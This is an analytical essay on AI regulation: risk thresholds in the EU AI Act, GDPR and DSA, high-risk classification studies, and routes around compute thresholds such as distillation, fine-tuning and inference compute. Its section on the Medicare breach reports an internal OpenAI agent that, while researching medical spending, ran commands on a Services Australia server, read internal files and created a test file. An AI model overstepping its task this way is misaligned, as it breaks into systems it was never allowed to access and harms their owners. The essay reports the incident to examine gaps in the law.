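The AI Act gives priority to serious harm to individuals, an approach that Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call "severity-first" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The legislators listed uses that could seriously interfere with people's rights. Probability matters later, for example when a provider argues under Article 6(3) that its system poses no significant risk. The discounts do too little harm to any individual to count as severe, so nobody assesses their combined effect across 20 million cases.

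Gasiola and colleagues have a good reason for not simply multiplying probability by severity. A terrible but very unlikely harm would then count as a minor risk, yet the Act bans some practices without weighing how probable the harm is, including, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

Some harms to rights are also hard to value in money. In 2021 the Commission said it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights, though courts sometimes do. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. At that rate, a fault that did the same to a million people would cost €400 million.

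An estimate of the probability of harm can also leave out the number of people exposed. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations with a chatbot leaves a user seriously worse off. The risk is 0.001 per cent for a single conversation, but over a million conversations a year, the expected number of harmed users is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent. The Act doesn't specify which of these figures counts as the probability of harm, and Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in either the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines.

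In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that no major framework for AI states acceptable risk as a number. Aviation rules do, allowing a function as critical as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set a maximum failure probability for an AI system and that testers estimate whether the system stays below it. This would make the law more exact, but a maximum rate alone would not distinguish the lender from the app, since both are wrong 5 per cent of the time. To account for the number of decisions, the authority would have to set a lower rate for systems that make more of them.

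The number of decisions also affects which duties make sense. The lender could have a person decide every mortgage in 100 hours a year. The app's owner would need about 6,000 full-time staff to have a person decide every discount, and this would prevent $2 million in losses. Checking a random sample of 2,000 discounts would take 1,000 hours and measure the error rate to within about one percentage point. If legislators wanted to cover decisions like the discounts, they would do better to require audits and automatic refunds than a human decision in each case.

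### Rules that count people

Some EU rules do take the number of users into account. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess and reduce their systemic risks. The term is broader than in the AI Act and includes the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, fundamental rights and the well-being of minors. These duties apply whether or not a platform makes a serious decision about any particular user.

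Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, which ties it to the most advanced models. They also want regulators to consider collective harms that exceed the sum of the individual ones. If a chatbot gives a million voters the wrong election date, each may lose their vote, and the country may end up with a different government. A threshold based on the effect on one person would miss the second, larger harm.

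But the number of users doesn't measure how severe the consequences could be. A support forum for 2 million psychiatric patients falls below a threshold that a platform where 45 million people share holiday photos meets.

The GDPR takes account of both the scale of data processing and the sensitivity of the data. Article 35 requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing likely to pose a high risk, and it specifically lists large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "large scale". Data protection authorities consider how many people the processing affects, in total or as a share of the relevant population, as well as the amount of data, the duration and the geographical area. A hospital's processing of patient records normally counts as large-scale,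 but a single doctor's does not.

This test would treat the psychiatric forum more sensibly than a count of users does. But an organisation between the size of a doctor's practice and a hospital cannot be sure whether it has to carry out an assessment. That uncertainty is tolerable because the duty requires only an assessment, which a cautious organisation can do anyway.

### Harm without a decision about anyone

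AI systems can also do harm without deciding anything about an identified person. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the internal agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

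The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

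OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later.

Even if Australia had copied all the main decision-level laws in Europe and North America, none would have applied to the agent beforehand. Article 22 of the GDPR and Colorado's law apply to decisions about a person, and the agent was gathering figures on spending. The AI Act's list includes some uses in health care, such as sorting emergency patients, but not research into costs. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers systems that help run the infrastructure safely, not an outside agent that might attack it. The American memorandum and Canada's Directive govern the AI that public bodies use themselves,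 but here the public body was the victim.

These laws define a decision by its effect on someone's rights or access to services. The agent exploited the server by running a command, which changed neither for any patient, though a lawyer could still call the choice to do so a consequential decision.

Australia had no general AI law to fill the gap. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act would not have covered the agent's research either. The amendment, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs for decisions that significantly affect individuals.

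That left ordinary criminal law, which applies to hacking with or without AI but usually depends on what a person intended or knew. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, said in November that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government had already ordered a review of its response. The review's *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published in September, include the question of whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties are sufficient.

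Albanese called the direct effects minor but warned that an incident elsewhere could be more serious. The breach is therefore good evidence that decision-level laws have a gap, but weak evidence of how much harm that gap allows. An agent that ran its own commands on a hospital's medication system or a bank's payment system could do far more damage, again without deciding anything about a named patient or customer.

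The government's planned reforms target developers. A new regulator could penalise AI companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to stop. None of these proposals depends on a decision about a person.

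### Lists that legislators fix in advance

When an AI system makes decisions about people, someone still has to work out whether its use counts as high-risk. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 systems for use in companies, based on drafts of the AI Act. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and could not place the remaining 40 per cent. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anything from 18 to 58 per cent. The unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

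These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 106 systems became the first batch in appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which grew to 641 systems. But the database still uses criteria from 2023, which don't include the exemptions in Article 6(3), and most of its systems come from industry.

The newer study from appliedAI Institute for Europe applied the final Act to 628 German startups. The researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from public sources such as company websites. A language model classified the uses, and legal experts then reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 startups, or 11 per cent. They put 25.4 per cent of the other 559 in the high-risk class.

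The two studies used different samples and methods as well as different versions of the text, so the fall in unclear cases from 40 to 11 per cent does not show that the final Act is much easier to apply. Some cases remained unclear because the website left out a crucial fact. For example, the researchers could not tell whether one startup's software, which tracks human movement in video, could also identify the people.

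appliedAI Institute for Europe compares its 25.4 per cent with the Commission's 2021 forecast that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the forecast does not hold for German startups. But the forecast counted applications, while the study counted startups and classed each one by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each on average. If every use independently had a 7 per cent chance of being high-risk, the share of startups with at least one would be

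1 − 0.93^4 ≈ 0.25

A company's products tend to resemble one another, so the real share of high-risk uses is probably above 7 per cent, but it could easily be within the Commission's range. The estimate also does not account for the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would lower the share.

To study the people who have to classify AI systems under the Act, Schnitzer and colleagues built an online questionnaire that leads users through its categories, and 78 employees of a large international company tried it on AI systems. The researchers observed 11 of them. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, even though the tool offered definitions and examples. Of the observed participants who gave feedback, only half felt confident using the tool on their own. The researchers did not record how often participants reached the right answer.

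The hardest question was whether the system, or a product it is part of, needs an outside safety assessment under one of 20 other EU laws, which would also make the system high-risk. Nine participants said this question was a problem, and others struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently. So some of the confusion about the high-risk class comes from product law, and would remain even if the list of decisions about people were clear.

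A clear list can still cover the wrong decisions. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, cited by Levy and Perl, criticizes the AI Act's categories as predefined and rigid. The Act lists credit scoring and public benefits but does not name private rentals. A program that predicts whether a tenant will pay the rent may count as credit scoring, while one that predicts whether the tenant will annoy the neighbours probably falls outside the list, although either can lead a landlord to deny someone a home. Canada's questionnaire handles unforeseen uses better because officials score each system separately, but this takes more work than checking a list.

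Defenders of lists reply that lists are predictable. A bank knows before it buys a credit-scoring system that the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, but it may need a court to settle whether an unusual decision has a "similarly significant" effect under the GDPR. Hacker and colleagues, who criticise the Act's definition of systemic risk, similarly accept that legislators may use fixed thresholds for models for clarity or to spare small companies, provided nobody mistakes them for a measurement of risk.

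Regulators can also explain a list without changing it. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines with examples of high-risk systems in various sectors and invited comments until 23 June, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Such examples should help, since participants in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of support.

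Legislators can also close gaps, sometimes quickly. Hacker and colleagues discuss Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale on the social network X. Many of the victims were identifiable, but the AI Act's list of high-risk uses offered them little protection because it covers decisions such as who gets a loan or a job. The EU then added a ban on "nudification" apps to the Act, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying", December 2026).

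The Commission has less freedom when it acts alone. It can add a use to the high-risk list only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It might be able to add tenant screening under essential services. It could not add the task given to OpenAI's agent, because research into medical spending is outside the eight areas and poses little risk as described. The list classifies systems by their intended purpose, and the agent's did not include breaking into a server.

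## Avoiding model-level thresholds: distillation, fine-tuning and computation at use

A model-level threshold applies to a model whatever task someone gives it, so it avoids the gap that the Medicare breach exposed. Its weakness is that it relies on counting training compute. If a developer can reach the same capability with less counted compute, the model stays below the threshold but has the same possible consequences.

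*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could be used to avoid compute thresholds: extensive fine-tuning, reusing existing models (mainly through distillation), enlarging a trained model, and using more computation when the model is run. It estimates how much training compute each technique saves and suggests how the law could account for it.

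Developers have ordinary reasons to use all four. A small distilled model is cheaper to run, fine-tuning makes a general model useful in a clinic, and a model that reasons for longer gives better answers. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could avoid the law, but do not accuse any company of having done so. Distilling a model to save electricity results in the same counted compute as distilling it to stay out of the EU's systemic-risk class.

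A company's motive is a poor basis for deciding what counts as training compute, though it might matter when a regulator sets a fine. Suspicious facts often have innocent explanations. An estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, may only reflect how many processors the company could rent. A company that trains a huge model and never sells it may have found it too expensive to run. If a rule counts the same operations whatever the reason for them, the regulator doesn't have to argue about motives.

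### Distillation and what the EU counts

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". In the original method, the student learned the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the legal institute LawAI, explains that the term now also covers training on a strong model's written answers, or having the strong model grade a weaker one's attempts.

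Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces training compute by up to about tenfold, so a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP may be as capable as an ordinary model trained with 10^25. Tenfold is best read as an upper limit. They infer it largely from how much smaller distilled models are than the models that taught them, which varies widely. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the language model BERT, while DistilBERT is only 40 per cent smaller. In a direct comparison they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. At that rate, a distilled model would need 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match an ordinary model trained with 10^25.

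When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in January 2025, the AI Act did not say how to count compute for a distilled model. The European Commission settled this in its guidelines that July. The distilled model's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher model but includes the compute used to generate non-public training data.

Suppose the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens, then trains a new 70-billion-parameter model on them.

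| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Does it count for the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing 2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Training the student | 8.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Counted total | 2.5 × 10^24 | |

The student's count is a quarter of the EU's threshold, although the whole project took more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The count depends heavily on how selective the developer is. If it has the teacher write 20 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, the count rises to 1.7 × 10^25 and the student crosses the threshold. If it then publishes the data, the count could drop twentyfold, to 8.4 × 10^23, although the student hasn't changed. The European Commission exempts public data because a provider may be unable to tell them apart from other text on the internet. The exemption makes sense for a company that downloads the data,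 but less sense for the company that generated them. Publishing has a drawback for the developer, since competitors can then train on the same data.

When a company distils a competitor's closed model, the compute used to generate the training data counts towards the threshold because the data are not public. But the company can only guess at that compute, because it doesn't know how many parameters the competitor's model has.

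Another passage in the European Commission's guidelines suggests broader coverage. It treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one technique that makes it hard to tell one model from the next. On that reading, a provider that distils its own systemic-risk model might still have the same model, with the same duties. Yet the annex leaves the teacher's training out of the compute count even where teacher and student are the same model. Perhaps the duties carry over but the compute does not, though the guidelines don't make this clear. Neither passage would extend the teacher's duties to a student model made by a competitor.

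Pistillo and Villalobos also imagine an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to produce a student below it. The Act's model duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market. But the European Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others. A teacher that a company needs to build the model it sells arguably qualifies. If so, the company would have duties for the teacher, though still not necessarily for the student.

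A distilled model that matches the most advanced models belongs in the systemic-risk class even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider's duties apply from the moment it qualifies. But the European Commission may never learn that such a model qualifies. According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider currently has to notify it only if a model crosses the compute threshold or results from a large modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. A provider whose small model performs unexpectedly well therefore does not have to notify the Commission.

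### New York's distillation clause

Of the American states compared above, only New York tried to cover distilled models by name. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that its developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million, or one that someone distilled from such a model, spending more than $5 million on computation for the final training run.

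At the prices Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, while $100 million, the minimum cost of an ordinary frontier model, buys about 1.4 × 10^26. New York's clause would therefore have covered student models trained with about a twentieth of the compute that an ordinary frontier model needed. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend two remedies. One is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU, which would have a similar effect. The other is to cover a student model of any size if its teacher is above the threshold. New York combined the two ideas, and its $5 million minimum would have excluded students and hobbyists who distil a large model for a few hundred dollars.

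The clause had gaps. The duties applied only to "large developers", which had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have produced a frontier model but had no duties. The New York State Senate also defined distillation narrowly, as supervised learning that produces a smaller model with similar capabilities. A developer could have argued that the definition did not apply if it used the original model only to grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or if the new model was as large as the original.

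Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, leaving the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's law, the model for most of the changes, never had a distillation clause.

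Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils a student with 10^25, for about $7 million. Under the original Act, the student was a frontier model, and the developer could not release it if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended Act, the student is no longer a frontier model. The teacher still is, even if the developer never releases it, and a large developer has to assess the catastrophic risks of using it internally. New York therefore now covers an unreleased teacher more clearly than the EU does, but it leaves out the student, which is the model customers use.

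### The disputes over distillation in 2026

While New York was dropping its clause, distillation became a political issue for a different reason, as American companies accused Chinese competitors of using it to copy their models. In February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not object to distillation itself, and noted that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

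Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, in a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. Tian Feng, formerly of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, dismissed the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also quote him as saying that distillation is widely used across the industry.

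The American government took the American companies' side. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six Chinese companies and asserted that distillation was the core of their development strategy and had significantly cut the time and money they needed. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

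The advisory is better evidence that the campaigns took place than of what they achieved. For example, the NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before GPT-5 came out, so it could only have used GPT-5 for later updates. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from distillation and how much from the Chinese companies' own engineering. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector.

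Sokhansanj makes the same point with Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, compared with 13 million for MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help.

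Sokhansanj also rejects the word "theft" for distillation, because a distiller never obtains the model's parameters or code. Copyright does not protect text that a model wrote without enough human authorship, and trade-secret law is a poor fit for answers that any customer can get. The clearer legal wrong is using false identities to get around a ban, which may breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking. He therefore recommends that the government go after fraudulent access and help companies share information about it, without creating a new property right in what models write.

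The Chinese companies apparently wanted better models for less money, and there is no sign that they were trying to stay below the compute thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. But such a campaign adds little to the compute count. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, or 32 billion in total. If a 405-billion-parameter model wrote them and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on them once, the two steps together would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of the EU's threshold. The smaller model's developer would still need to train it on trillions of other tokens first, so the campaign replaces only part of the work.

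A regulator that looks only at the student's compute has almost no chance of noticing distillation. The teacher's provider has a better chance, because it can see when accounts share payment details or run at full capacity from their first day. But it can still miss data that a distiller buys from third parties who had ordinary conversations with the model, a route that Martindale describes as hard to close.

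### Fine-tuning and the one-third criterion

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's parameters, so the developer begins with the model's existing capabilities and usually needs very little extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. A law that treated each of them as a new frontier model would be unworkable.

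They therefore look for the point at which fine-tuning turns into further general training. In the scaling data they use, a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable is a 2 per cent fall in loss, which requires compute to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. Under their proposal, fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute, in one step or several.

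The derivation assumes that a unit of compute adds about as much capability in fine-tuning as in ordinary training. Reasoning training has since undermined that assumption. A 15 per cent threshold would not have covered the step from GPT-4o to o1, which by Epoch AI's estimate took less than 10 per cent more compute.

In the EU, the compute a provider uses to fine-tune its own model counts in full toward the threshold. The European Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

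The European Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion new tokens takes nearly six times as much compute for a model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 70 billion. Under a fixed compute threshold, someone modifying the larger model would become a provider after training on less text than someone modifying the smaller one. The one-third threshold is high for both models, at about 5 trillion new tokens each. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it.

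The one-third criterion gives odd results for the largest models. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25. That is 30 per cent of the original compute, so the criterion doesn't make the company a provider. If the company had used the same amount to train a general-purpose model from scratch, the Act would presume that the model posed systemic risk. Yet a company that uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^23 exceeds the one-third threshold, although it used only 1/375 as much compute as the first company.

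The contrast is less absurd because the two companies would have different duties. The smaller one would only have to document its own modification, publish a summary of the data it used and have a copyright policy for that data. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, from adversarial testing to incident reports. The first company avoids those duties by staying at 30 per cent.

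If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute went into the original model, the European Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company in the example would then become a provider, because its change used more than four times that much compute. So a modifier can benefit from learning the original figure, and the original provider can decide whether to share it.

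A gap can also arise just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the modification adds only 31 per cent to the original compute, less than the one-third at which the criterion treats the modifier as a provider. Since the original provider didn't make the change, possibly nobody has to notify the Commission. If the modifier added 3 × 10^24 instead, it would exceed one-third and have to count the original training compute as well, so the presumption would apply to its model.

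### Several small changes, and the American rules

The one-third criterion compares "the modification" with "the original model", and the European Commission's section on modifiers has no rule for adding up successive changes. Suppose a model was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company modifies it three times, each time using 30 per cent of the total so far. The total rises to about 2.2 times the original (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The company has added more compute than the original provider used, but no single change used more than a third of the total before it.

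A company that split up its training in this way would be taking a risk, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying question is still whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission could treat the three steps as one modification, especially if the company had planned them together. It would have a harder case against three unrelated companies that each improved the previous one's open-weight model. They might not have intended to avoid the threshold, and the last one might not know about the earlier modifications.

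The American state laws count later training more simply. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. According to Cooley, New York took this definition almost word for word from California's SB 53, and later training can push a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed below it. A developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by stopping its main run at 9 × 10^25 operations and classing the remaining training as fine-tuning.

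The rule is weaker when another company continues the work. The New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold, but neither company has used that much. A court could read the definition to include the inherited compute, since the test itself counts the original run. On the more natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model.

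California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, fine-tuning created a new covered model only if the starting model was already covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A smaller change produced a "covered model derivative". The fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 was 30 per cent of the training computation of a model at the 10^26 threshold but only 3 per cent for a model trained with ten times as much, so it would have covered proportionally smaller changes as models grew.

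| Change | EU guidelines | New York's amended Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer adds 2 × 10^25 to its own model of 9 × 10^25 | Counts, and the model was already above 10^25 | Counts, and takes the model over 10^26 | Apparently would not have counted |
| Another company adds 2 × 10^25 to that model | 22 per cent, so no new provider | Model above 10^26, but probably no frontier developer | Not covered |
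| Another company adds 1.5 × 10^25 to a model of 5 × 10^25 | 30 per cent, so no new provider | Total of 6.5 × 10^25, so not covered | Not covered |
| Another company adds 4 × 10^25 to a model of 2 × 10^26 | 20 per cent, so no new provider | Probably no new frontier developer | New covered model |

A modifier could avoid all three rules in the second and third cases. The original provider of an EU systemic-risk model keeps its own duties, but the Commission's reason for the one-third line is that a provider cannot foresee the effects of large modifications by others. The effects of a 30 per cent change, which falls below that line, are not obviously easier to foresee than those of a 34 per cent change.

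Enlarging a model is similar to fine-tuning. The developer copies a small model's trained parameters into a larger network and trains the whole network, which uses 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training from scratch, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce any parameters that a provider reuses, so splitting the work into two stages doesn't hide any compute, but the total is still lower. If enlargement halves the compute required, a model with a total just below 10^25 FLOP may perform like one trained from scratch with almost 2 × 10^25.

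### More computation at use

A developer can also leave the model as it is and let it work harder on each question. It can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a programming problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

This works well only if something can identify the correct attempt. A programmer can run tests on code, and a proof checker can verify a proof. For an essay or a medical judgement, the user may have to choose among 22 answers without such a check.

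Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains usually level off beyond that, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if its user paid for the extra inference compute.

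These ratios come from an analysis that Villalobos co-wrote in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and should be read as rough orders of magnitude. Newer results confirm the direction of the effect but don't provide an updated ratio. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher with more computation at inference, but OpenAI had also given it extra training. The AI Security Institute measures the effect of inference more directly by plotting completed attack steps against tokens used, but doesn't convert it into an equivalent amount of training.

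Heavy inference is expensive for a popular product, so developers can make only limited use of it to get around the law. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, another uses 10^24, and both follow a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. The larger model then has about 910 billion parameters and the smaller one 91 billion. An ordinary 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP from the larger model and a tenth of that from the smaller one.

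If the smaller model needs 100 times its usual inference compute to match the larger one, each answer takes ten times as much compute as one from the larger model. If it needs 1,000 times, each answer takes a hundred times as much. The second developer saved 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training, and the extra inference compute uses up that saving after about 6 billion answers in the first case and 550 million in the second. A chatbot with a billion users could reach either figure within a week, but a group that wants only a few thousand very good answers will never reach them.

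This is awkward for laws aimed at catastrophic risk, because someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a few successful runs. In the AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the hardest network at a median cost of $168. An attacker who spent a hundred times as much on a weaker model would pay $16,800 per run, far less than the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for 10^26 FLOP of training. The attacker could afford that, but whether the weaker model would succeed depends on the task.

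The law has barely responded to computation at use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act's compute threshold, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none attached a duty to inference. Only the AI Act is binding law, which limits the finding, but the American state thresholds also count only training compute.

There are partial exceptions. The EU counts inference that produces private training data, as the distillation example showed. A provider whose model is already in the systemic-risk class must manage its risks throughout its life, which should include risks that arise when customers run it for longer. New York's original RAISE Act explicitly required large developers to describe how they would test whether running a model "with increased computational resources" could raise the risk of critical harm. The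 amended Act has no such requirement. In any case, the duty applied only to models above the threshold, whereas the gap concerns models below it.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the model's training compute. But a customer can use ten times the normal amount of inference one day and a thousand times the next, so the same model would move in and out of the regulated class. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not know this has happened, because anyone can run it on their own machines. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement would be hard in mathematics and coding, where inference can replace so much training that hundreds of smaller models might need monitoring.

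A more practical approach is to place duties on the companies that run models for others. Ansari classifies 20 possible measures for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference, and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. Cloud companies could, for instance, check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computation. Monitoring individual requests, however, would intrude on privacy much more than monitoring a training run.

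The readiness ratings are less reassuring when someone is trying to defeat the measures. Ansari considers none of the measures adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and notes that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and disagreed on two, each time by one step towards caution.

### Splitting a training run across sites

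Some proposals for enforcing compute rules depend on finding the large data centres where developers train advanced models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines whether a developer could evade this kind of enforcement by spreading a training run over many smaller sites, which newer training methods make easier. Spreading the run doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the developer still crosses the legal threshold and breaks the law if it fails to notify. The paper's suggested countermeasures include using whistleblowers, chip tracking and forensic accounting to guard against concealment, and setting memory and compute limits for clusters of processors.

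### Ranking the routes

The table lists the routes from easiest to hardest for a developer that wants a capable model outside the regulated class. The order is a judgement based on the arithmetic above, because the studies behind it measured different techniques on different models.

| Route | Cost to the developer | Loss of capability | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying another company's model by less than a third | Low to moderate: about $10 million for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | None, since the model improves | Fairly easy if the original is known and the modifier keeps records |
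| Distilling another company's model | Low | Uncertain, and probably greater on tasks the data do not cover | Hard for a regulator, easier for the teacher's provider |
| More computation at use | Low for a few answers, prohibitive for a mass product | Small where someone can check the answers, larger elsewhere | Very hard, especially on private machines |
| Distilling an unreleased teacher | High, unless the company already has the teacher | Small to moderate | Possible through audits and cloud records |
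| Splitting training across sites | Moderate, with more complicated engineering | Little | Hard, but the developer is breaking the law |

Few large companies have a good reason to choose any of these routes just to avoid the law. A developer with $20 billion in revenue won't weaken its main product to escape a duty to publish a safety framework. The incentive is stronger for a smaller company facing the EU's full set of duties, especially if a small change of plan would keep it below the threshold. Even then, saving money on computing will usually matter more than saving money on compliance.

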